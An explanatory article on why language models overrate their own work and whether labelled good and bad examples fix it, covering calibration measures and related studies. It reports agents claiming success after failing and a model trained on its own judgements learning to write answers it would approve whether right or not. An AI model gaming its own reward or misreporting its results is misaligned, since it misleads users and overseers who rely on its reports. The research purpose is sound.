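# Self-evaluation against labelled good and bad examples as a remedy for AI models overrating their own work

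## What overrating is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge work as well as produce it, and developers often ask them to judge their own. They tend to judge it too generously. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that in a project where Claude designed web pages, the models confidently praised designs they had just produced, even when any human viewer could see that the work was mediocre. The engineer found the tendency strongest in design, where no test can settle whether a layout looks polished or generic, but the models also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable outcomes. One proposed remedy is to show the model labelled examples of good and bad work, either in the prompt or in training, before it judges its own. The examples might bring the model's average score down to the right level,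 and they might also help it tell its good work from its bad. These two effects need separate measures.

### Self-evaluation and overrating

Self-evaluation is a model's judgement of its own work. It can take the form of a score (seven out of ten for an essay), a verdict (right or wrong) or a probability of being correct. When the model writes the probability out, e.g. "80%", researchers call it verbalized confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) instead showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability that the model assigned to the word "True". They called this probability P(True).

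Overrating is the average self-score minus the average score the work deserves, when the difference is positive:

$$\text{overrating} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

Here N is the number of pieces of work, s is the model's self-score for each piece and q is the score the piece deserves. For answers that are either right or wrong, q is 1 or 0, the average of q is the model's accuracy, and overrating is the same as overconfidence. The deserved score has to come from outside the model, for example from an answer key, a software test or a human marker.

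*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, describes overconfidence as well documented. Smaller models are overconfident on most tasks and larger ones mainly on hard tasks, though the survey also cites a coaching task on which models were underconfident. Authorship seems to account for part of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it.

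People act on these judgements. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge from a model's explanation alone how likely its answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their trust without helping them spot errors. Overrating is more serious in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, because when an agent fails but reports success, its report may be the user's only source on what happened.

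Self-scores also affect revision. In many systems, a model drafts an answer, judges the draft and revises it only if the judgement is negative, so overrating can prevent revision. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged all its answers correct on two benchmarks, so the revision step never ran. *ATLAS* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with Self-Refine, another method of this type, which stopped after a single check on most questions.

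A model trained on its own scores can learn to raise those scores without improving its work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for solutions that the same model then judged correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. When the researchers kept training well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write solutions that it would judge correct whether or not they were.

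### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Discrimination is the ability to score better work higher than worse work, whatever the average score. A model can be fairly good at one and poor at the other. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows that on multiple-choice questions, the confidence of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exceeded its accuracy but was still generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

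The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

M is the number of bins, and |B| is the number of answers in a bin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It is also never smaller than overrating, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall average but add up in ECE.

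The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. Because errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score more. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one at 60% adds 0.36. Both calibration and discrimination affect the score.

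AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC cannot be used to detect overrating.

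For graded work such as essays, the corresponding measure is rank correlation, which compares the order of the self-scores with the order of the deserved scores. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). If three essays deserve 3, 5 and 7 out of ten and the model gives them 8, 8.5 and 9, it overrates them by 3.5 points on average, but the rank correlation is still 1 because the order is the same.

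### An example with ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. The table compares three ways in which it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Overrating | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 80% for the right answers, 20% for the wrong ones | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |

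If the model reports 90% confidence in each of the ten answers and five are right, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points. All ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE is 0.40. The Brier score is 0.41, the average of 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one. If the model instead reports 50% for every answer, the overrating is gone and ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which five answers are wrong. A remedy could achieve this by teaching the model only that about half its answers are wrong.

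Stating 80% and 20% gives a worse ECE of 0.20, because the 80% answers are always right and the 20% answers are always wrong. But these reports are by far the most useful of the three for a user who wants to know which answers to check.

The Brier score can be split into three terms that show where an improvement comes from. It equals calibration (the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin), minus resolution (how widely accuracy varies between bins), plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.25 here. The model that always gives 90% confidence scores 0.16 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.41, the one that always gives 50% scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and the one that separates its right answers from its wrong ones scores 0.04 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.04. The fall from 0.41 to 0.25 comes entirely from calibration, so a lower Brier score alone is weak evidence that a model has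 learned to identify its errors.

Measurements show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of reading a model's confidence. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were between 0.036 and 0.043, with no statistically reliable difference between the best and worst. But one had more than double the resolution of another, although the pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each.

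AUROC also has a weakness, which Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. One simulated judge ignored the answer and looked only at how hard each question was, yet it reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model may therefore reach a high AUROC by recognising hard questions, which is useful, without inspecting its own work. Comparing several answers to the same question removes this shortcut, because the difficulty is the same for each answer.

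Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

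### Lenient thresholds and poor sensitivity

Signal detection theory can describe what is wrong with a judge that approves too much. Cacioli (2026) applies it to language models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. In self-evaluation, each piece of work gives the judge some evidence that it is good. Good pieces tend to give more evidence than bad ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge approves a piece when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from good work and the average from bad work, measured in standard deviations.

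Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 2, with bell-shaped evidence that averages 0 for bad work and 2 for good. At a lenient threshold of −1, it approves 84% of the bad work and nearly all the good. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts approval of bad work to 16%, while the judge still approves 84% of the good. For a judge with a sensitivity of only 0.5, the same change also cuts approval of bad work from 84% to 16%, but approval of good work falls from 93% to 31%. Moving the threshold does not change how far apart good and bad work look to either judge, so AUROC stays at about 0.92 for the first and 0.64 for the second.

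Telling the judge to be stricter may be enough to move its threshold, but to become more sensitive it must notice features of the work that it previously missed or misread. Labelled examples could plausibly improve sensitivity or just move the threshold, since a prompt full of low scores suggests that low scores are normal, while a well-chosen bad example also shows what a fault looks like.

Threshold and sensitivity are distinct, but estimates of either depend on marking the model's answers correctly. On trivia questions, Cacioli found that the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better than Mistral-7B-Instruct on ECE (0.089 against 0.112) but worse on an index of sensitivity (1.39 against 1.97). The conclusion was that Mistral needed a different threshold rather than more capability. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), a revised analysis of the same answers, reports that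 the automatic marking had missed many correct answers, especially those inside longer sentences. With corrected marks, the index is 1.35 for Llama and 1.12 for Mistral, which reverses their order and casts doubt on that conclusion.

### Few-shot prompts, post-training and model graders

A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples before the actual task. Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, placed ten trivia questions with their reference answers before the question they wanted answered, which kept the model's replies short. The examples influence the reply without changing the model.

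After a model learns to predict text, developers usually post-train it on sample responses and reward it for responses that people prefer. In six open models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 3.7 points on average but worsened calibration, adding 0.13 to expected calibration error (ECE).

Developers also use models as graders, because human marking is slow and expensive. The grader, or evaluator, receives a task and a piece of work, often with written criteria, and returns a score or verdict. It may be a different model or a separate run of the one that did the work. Using a separate grader does not by itself remove the leniency, as the engineer at Anthropic found when a separate Claude evaluator was still generous to model-made work before tuning.

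## How self-evaluation against labelled examples works

Without examples, a model that scores its own essay must judge what a seven out of ten looks like from its instructions and training alone. To give it a comparison, the developer supplies exemplars, which are labelled or scored samples of work. Exemplars are contrastive when they include both good and bad work, labelled as such.

### The procedure

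The developer first collects samples of the kind of work the model will judge. The samples should vary in quality, because equally mediocre ones offer no contrast.

Each sample then needs a label from outside the model, such as a test result or a human mark. A grader can also supply labels if developers have already compared its scores with people's. Labelling errors carry through to the self-evaluation. For example, if a lenient model supplies the labels, a model that judges its work against those examples will be too lenient as well.

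The developer picks a few good and a few bad examples from the labelled samples. They should be similar in length and topic because the model may pick up on any difference between the two groups. If all the good essays are long and all the bad ones are short, it could learn to reward length.

The developer also states why each sample got its label, because a bare "3/10" leaves the model to guess which feature was at fault. The exemplars and reasons go before the new work, followed by a request for a judgement. It is sensible to ask for the faults first and the score second, so that the score can depend on the faults. A short invented prompt for judging science explanations might read:

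> An experienced teacher scored these four explanations for twelve-year-olds from 1 to 10. Judge the new explanation by the same standard.
>
> Example 1, on the seasons: "The Earth's axis is tilted, so each half of the planet leans towards the Sun for part of the year. That half gets stronger light and longer days, which warm it up." Good, 9/10. It gives the right cause and connects it to the warmth.
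>
> Example 2, on the seasons: "The Earth's path around the Sun is not a perfect circle, so its distance from the Sun changes. We get summer when the Earth is closest and winter when it is farthest away." Bad, 2/10. The cause is wrong. The Earth is closest to the Sun in January, and the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.
>
> Example 3, on floating ice: "Water expands when it freezes, so ice takes up more room than the water it came from. This makes it less dense than water, and less dense things float." Good, 9/10. Each step follows from the one before.
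>
> Example 4, on floating ice: "Ice has special properties that ordinary liquid water does not have. These properties let it stay on the surface, which is why ice cubes float in a drink." Bad, 3/10. It reads well, but "special properties" explains nothing.
>
> New explanation, on the phases of the Moon: "As the Moon travels around us, the Earth's shadow covers a different part of it each night. When the shadow has moved away completely, we see a full Moon." List any faults, then give a score from 1 to 10.

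The new explanation is wrong. The phases depend on how much of the Moon's sunlit half faces the Earth, whereas the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses. But the explanation reads as smoothly as the good examples, so a model might well give it an 8. Comparing it with example 2 could help, because both explanations name a plausible but false cause.

### Choosing the source and the setting

The labelled examples can come from the model's own past work or from other writers. The model's own work is useful because it contains the faults the model tends to commit. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, note that a human reply on Reddit may get a low rating for being rude. Chatbots are rarely rude, so a model learns little about its own weaknesses from such a reply. A random sample of the model's past work also shows roughly how often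 it fails.

On hard tasks, a model may have produced little good work, so the developer has to get good examples from people or stronger models. If people wrote all the good examples and the model wrote all the bad ones, the model can learn to identify who wrote an example instead of judging its quality.

The developer can put the labelled examples in the prompt or use them in training. Examples in a prompt are easy to swap, but the model has to reread them for every judgement, and the prompt can hold only a limited number. In training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters using a much larger set of labelled examples, after which the model can judge without any in the prompt. Errors in the labels are then harder to remove, and changing the standard requires retraining.

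### Four explanations of why it might help

Labelled examples might work by showing the model what each score means. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 models as judges and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale. A judge that gives almost everything an 8 or a 9 may have no clear standard for a 4, and scored examples supply one, just as marked essays do for human examiners. If this is how the method works, the average self-score should move to the level set by the labels, while the order of the scores should stay much the same, though pieces that used to tie at 8 may now get different scores. This explanation applies mainly to marks out of ten, because a probability such as 80% already has a fixed meaning.

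The model might instead use the examples to estimate how often work fails. A model judging a single answer may not know what share of similar answers are wrong, and a prompt in which two of four examples are bad suggests that about half are. If so, the model's confidence should depend on the share of good examples in the prompt, even when that share is misleading. A model that is right 90% of the time could underrate itself after seeing equal numbers of good and bad examples.

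Exemplars might go further and teach the model what failure looks like. After reading example 2 in the prompt above, the model might check whether the stated cause is true when it otherwise would not have. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity would rise, so it should give bad work lower scores without lowering the scores of good work. Exemplars from a related task should also help more than those from an unrelated one.

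Finally, the criticism in the prompt might only set a severe tone. If so, good and bad work should both get lower marks, and a plain instruction to be strict should work just as well, since the content of the criticism would hardly matter.

When a model overrates its work, each of these effects can lower its average self-score, so a fall in overrating doesn't show which effect caused it. Only the features explanation predicts that the model will get better at telling good work from bad. Shuffling the labels, so that some good samples are labelled bad and some bad ones good, is a further test because it breaks the link between labels and quality while keeping the number of bad labels the same.

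| Explanation | Average self-score | Discrimination | Effect of shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the scale | Moves to the level the labels set | Unchanged, apart from broken ties | Weakens the benefit |
| How often work fails | Follows the share of good exemplars | Unchanged | Little difference |
| Features of failure | Falls mainly for bad work | Improves | Removes the benefit |
| Severe tone | Falls for good and bad work alike | Unchanged | Little difference |

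Several of these effects could occur together.

### Evidence from related tasks

A medical experiment gives clear evidence that examples can convey a failure rate. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the hospital discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. About 16% died. Without examples, the model predicted death for 36%. When the researchers added five past patients and their outcomes to the prompt, it predicted death for 18%. The figure was the same whether they chose patients similar to the new one or picked them at random.

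| Prompt | Predicted to die | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 36% | 75.1% | 0.227 | 0.858 |
| Five random patients | 18% | 82.7% | 0.145 | 0.809 |
| Five similar patients | 18% | 82.8% | 0.144 | 0.818 |

Accuracy and the Brier score improved, but AUROC fell, so the model had become worse at telling which patients would die. The researchers also raised accuracy to 86.5% without any examples, by fitting a new threshold to the model's original scores for each type of cancer.

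More deaths among the example patients also shifted the model's answers towards death, even when the examples were chosen at random and their number of deaths had nothing to do with the new patient. Shuffling the outcomes among similar patients did not measurably reduce AUROC, but in 48% of cases all five patients had the same outcome, so the shuffle changed nothing.

This loss of discrimination may not apply to self-evaluation. The examples came without reasons for the outcomes, so they gave the model less chance to learn what to look for. They also lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that length alone might have hurt the ranking. And the model was predicting deaths rather than judging its own work.

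Changes to a prompt can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares prompts with different amounts of detail, using models to classify answers as accurate or not. Lenient errors fell from 330 with the basic prompt to 249 with the longest, which would look like a large improvement to a user who checked only leniency. But strict errors rose from 76 to 226, and overall accuracy slipped from 96.6% to 96.0%.

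The features explanation also has some support. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests whether labelled examples improve models' judgements about AI-written text. With 16 examples, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions on short chats and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped, which suggests that a prompt as short as the invented one above might do little to improve discrimination. Even after 16 examples, post-trained models remained less sensitive than their versions without post-training in all five comparisons. On the paper's interpretation, examples show a model which properties go with which label but give it no new ability. If that is right, examples can help a model take account of faults it already notices, but they will not help it find an error in a proof it cannot follow.

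This might also explain why examples improved sensitivity here but harmed ranking in the medical experiment. Qwen3-8B could already rank patients well from each patient's own notes, and the outcomes of other patients were a weaker guide. Ranking patients only by how many of the five most similar earlier patients had died gave an AUROC of 0.72. Examples may help most where the model has misunderstood what the label means.

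### From contrast in writing to contrast in checking

Researchers first used pairs of good and bad examples to improve what a model writes. Gao and Das took questions from Reddit and from a cooking forum on StackExchange, and paired each question's highest-voted answer with its lowest-voted one. They put the pairs in the prompt and asked the model to analyse what made the preferred answers better before it wrote its own. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT's answers scored 0.58 on average with two ordinary examples and 0.69 with one pair and the analysis. When they replaced the unpopular human answers with ones the model had generated, the score was 0.70, so developers may not need to collect bad examples by hand.

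These gains are in writing, and they do not show that the model could judge its answers any better. However, the experiment also used contrasting examples for grading. GPT-4 scored the answers with good and bad examples in its prompt, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 on StackExchange and 0.58 on Reddit. Gao and Das give no figure for the same grader without the examples, so it is unknown how much the contrast helped.

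Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Contrast*, applied comparison to how a model checks its own answers. They first asked GPT-3.5 to review and revise its solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model corrected 48 wrong answers, made 52 right ones wrong and left 269 wrong answers uncorrected. The researchers had it evaluate its solutions ten times with different prompts. For 53.5% of the 269 uncorrected answers, at least eight of the ten evaluations found no error. For another 45.3%, the evaluations were inconsistent.

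Their remedy was to have the model solve a problem from several angles, compare the solutions, turn the differences into a checklist and revise. The solutions were not labelled. To test whether comparing is easier than evaluating, the researchers took 200 GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one task the model contrasted the two solutions, and in the other it evaluated the incorrect solution alone. People then checked its responses.

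| | Evaluation succeeded | Evaluation failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison succeeded | 132 | 39 | 171 |
| Comparison failed | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

In 39 cases, the model handled the comparison correctly but misjudged the incorrect solution when it saw it alone. The reverse happened only 8 times. This is good evidence that comparison is easier, but weaker evidence that it improves judgement, because the model had to identify how the two solutions differed but not decide which was right. The evaluation task also used only incorrect solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 200 out of 200. A high score could therefore reflect either an ability to detect errors or a tendency to reject solutions.

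Comparison without labels is likely to miss errors that both solutions share. In a further test, the model reached 70.1% accuracy after evaluating one incorrect solution and revising it. Contrasting a correct solution with an incorrect one raised this to 83.6%, and contrasting two solutions with different errors gave 75.5%. Contrasting two solutions with similar errors gave only 70.9%, presumably because a shared error does not show up as a difference. A labelled example could help in this case because the label identifies the shared feature as a fault.

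On the whole GSM8K test, the full method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.6% to 84.4%. A majority vote over eight solutions reached 83.5% at about the same cost, so most of the gain may come from having several solutions rather than from contrasting them. Researchers have since used contrast in grading itself. *CDRRM* (2026), for example, uses it to generate rubrics (written scoring criteria) for reward models, which score a model's responses during training.

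### Human precedents

Psychologists had already studied whether seeing other people's work corrects inflated self-assessments. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test. The weakest quarter believed they had answered an average of 12.9 questions correctly, but their true average was 9.2. Some weeks later, these 17 students and the 19 strongest each graded five classmates' unmarked tests and then assessed themselves again. The weak students graded less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.37 between their grades and the true scores, against 0.66 for the strong students. They also did not lower their self-ratings. The strong students, who had underestimated their rank, raised their estimates.

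Teaching the skill worked better. In another experiment by Kruger and Dunning, 19 weak performers on a ten-problem logic test studied a short training packet. Their average estimate of their own score fell from 5.3 to 1.0, which was close to the truth, while 18 untrained weak performers raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Critics have since questioned the size of the original effect. One objection, published in Scientific American, is that comparing percentile ranks greatly exaggerates how much the weakest overrate themselves. That objection does not apply directly to the figures above, which are numbers of correct answers.

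Frame-of-reference training, a method for preparing people who rate job performance, is closer to self-evaluation against labelled examples. A trainer explains the standards, describes behaviour at different levels and has the raters score a practice case. The trainer then tells them what score the case deserved and why. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled the research on this training and found that it improves accuracy. Differential accuracy, which reflects how well raters distinguish one person's performance from another's, was among the measures that improved most. An older approach, rater error training, warns people against habits such as leniency. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) reviews earlier findings that such warnings introduce biases of their own, whereas frame-of-reference training teaches accurate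 standards. For human raters, then, examples with explained scores seem to help more than instructions to be severe. However, the raters in this research were judging other people's performance, not their own.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have tested the whole method on a model's own work. Such a trial would have a model judge the same pieces of its work with good and bad examples, with only good ones, with only bad ones, with none, and with both kinds but shuffled labels. For each condition, it would measure separately how much the model overrates its work and how well it tells good work from bad. Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Kadavath and colleagues, for instance, showed a model 20 labelled examples before asking it to judge whether its own answer was true or false.

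The closest match to the full set of conditions is a study of grading other models' answers. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used RewardBench 2, a benchmark for graders. Each of its 1,753 questions came with four candidate answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 succeeded if it gave the best answer a higher score than the other three. Some prompts also included one or two scored examples from other questions.

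| Scored examples in the prompt | Questions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| One good answer | 72.4% |
| One bad answer | 73.8% |
| One of each | about 73% |
| One from a different category | 72.4% |

The figure for one good and one bad example is an average across the five question categories, weighted by their size. The differences are small compared with the margin of error, which was about two percentage points for the judge without examples. Using both examples did no better than using the bad one alone. When the judge scored each answer eight times and averaged the results, accuracy was 81.5% without examples and 81.7% with a bad one, so the benefit almost disappeared.

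Lail and Markham suggest that the examples anchored the scale, because an example from another category helped as much as a good one from the same category. Their way of counting successes supports this reading, since ties counted as failures and the judge tied on 20.4% of the questions without examples. Even a slightly wider spread of scores could therefore have produced the gain without any better grasp of quality. They did not try shuffled labels. The model also scored the examples itself, so a lenient judge would have taken its own lenient scores as the standard.

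## The same answer rated higher when it is the model's own

A model that overrates its own work may overrate everyone else's too, or only its own. To find out, researchers can keep an answer fixed and change who appears to have written it. Chat models make this easy because they process a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). Researchers can write text into either kind of turn, so an assistant turn can contain an answer the model never produced.

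### One answer, two apparent authors

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran this test on six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used a smaller and a larger version of each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Their main benchmark was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For every question, they placed each option in the assistant's turn and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct, then did the same with the option in the user's turn.

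The researchers asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. On average, all three methods gave higher confidence and a larger expected calibration error (ECE) when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answers | ECE, answer as model's own | ECE, answer as user's | ECE, model before post-training |
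|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Verbal label | 0.268 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's cut ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for verbal labels. The confidence gap was positive for every model and method, but its size varied widely. It was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model with percentages and 46 points for the larger Qwen model with verbal labels.

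Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since the model would otherwise have answered differently. They did not test this explanation. Sycophancy, models' common habit of agreeing with users too readily, does not fit the result, because it would have raised confidence in the user's answers.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Three of every four options were wrong, and the researchers put all four into the assistant's turn whether or not the model would have chosen them. The gaps therefore show the effect of apparent authorship, and might be different for answers the model actually chose. Also, for percentages and verbal labels, one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so some of the gap may come from the wording.

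The gap also appeared without multiple-choice options. On school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, it averaged between 0.075 and 0.196, depending on the task and method. The gap was small for some models on some tasks, such as the larger Gemma model on the mathematics problems, where it was at most 0.031. GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, had gaps on MMLU of 0.076 for P(True), 0.112 for percentages and 0.222 for verbal labels.

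### Post-training and the chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format, which marks which turn is the model's own, added only 0.027 to expected calibration error (ECE), about a fifth as much as post-training. They compared each original model with its post-trained version, which they ran both with and without the markers that separate the turns. They took confidence directly from the probabilities of the four option letters.

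Even so, presenting the answer as the user's reverses much of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE). With P(True), the post-trained models in chat format had an ECE 0.191 higher than the original models, and moving the answer to the user's turn removed about half of that difference. With verbal labels, the same change brought ECE below the original models' level.

### Relabelling as a cheap rival to labelled examples

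Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that developers present the model's answer as the user's whenever they ask the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no training or collection of good and bad work, and it barely lengthens the prompt. Labelled examples demand more in each respect, so they are worth using only if they do something that presenting the answer as the user's does not.

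Relabelling can also distort a test of whether examples help. The invented prompt about the phases of the Moon puts the new explanation in the user's turn, which already relabels it. If a researcher compared that prompt with a model's ordinary judgement of its own reply, some of any improvement might come from the change of turn. A fair comparison would put the work in the user's turn both with and without the examples.

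Models are still overconfident when the options appear as the user's, so exemplars have plenty left to improve. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The Brier scores are also poor. A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.19 without knowing anything about the questions. After relabelling, the six models averaged 0.21 with P(True), 0.35 with percentages and 0.18 with verbal labels. Much of this error may come from the remaining overconfidence, so the models may still have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

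Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether relabelling improves discrimination. In their plots, models gave one cluster of wrong answers up to 60% confidence when the answers appeared as their own, but almost none when the same answers came from the user. Relabelling may therefore lower confidence in some wrong answers more than it lowers confidence overall. But confidence in right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily, and examples that show what a fault looks like could separate them better.

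### A tendency to confirm

Models also lean towards approval when they check answers they really did choose. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again under the words "Your answer", judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

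The model got 75.5% of the questions right. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity was 1.67 and its criterion was −1.34. The criterion is the position of the approval threshold, measured from the midpoint between the average evidence for wrong answers and the average for right ones. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the judge approves too readily. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had nearly the same sensitivity, 1.63, but its criterion was closer to neutral, at −0.83, and it approved half of its wrong answers.

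This leniency limited what the model could fix. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of those it had approved. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt.

The pattern was different on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the "neutral" cases, the criterion was 0.15, close to unbiased. But sensitivity was only 0.53, and the model approved 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues left out the other two categories because the model approved nearly all its answers in them. The result therefore shows that the bias can disappear on some kinds of question, but not that it was absent from the whole task.

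To test whether the leniency was specific to the model's own answers, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the trivia questions. The prompt now labelled each answer "the candidate's answer" and did not indicate who had written it.

| Wrong answers the model checked | Approved | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible, by GPT-4o | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
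| Related but clearly wrong, by GPT-4o | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated, by GPT-4o | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

In a figure caption, Kumaran and colleagues describe the bias as specific to self-generated answers, but in an appendix they attribute it to the difficulty of the judgement. The second explanation fits the numbers better. The model approved at least 97% of right answers throughout. When that rate stays fixed, the criterion automatically moves towards zero as wrong answers become easier to reject. A model's own mistakes are also unusually hard for it to reject, because they are the answers it found most convincing.

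Relabelling seems to have a limit, since the model still approved 59% of its own wrong answers when nothing in the prompt identified them as its own. Hiding the author can remove the effect of the label, but it doesn't correct the false belief that produced the mistake, and neither would examples from other questions.

The study also suggests where to put the examples. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the instruction to check it. The classifier predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.908 for the best combination of outward signs, such as stated confidence. The model seems to have largely settled its verdict by the time it finished reading the answer. If the same holds for longer work, examples should come before the work, so they can affect how the model reads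 it. A request for strictness at the end may only move the threshold.

### How much models favour their own work over others'

Researchers often test for self-preference by showing a judge model two answers to the same question, one its own and one from another model, and asking which is better without saying which is which. Any favouritism must then be a response to the text itself. The judge may recognise its own style or find it more natural.

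A judge that often picks its own answers may just write better ones. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge chose its own answers minus the rate at which the majority of three strong models chose them. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, this difference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, but only 2.1 points for the 14B version. They concluded that larger judges are fairer.

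However, a judge that cannot tell which answer is better will also look biased on this measure. Suppose its own answers are better in one comparison out of ten. If it chooses at random, it will pick its own answer half the time, and its measured self-preference will be 40 percentage points.

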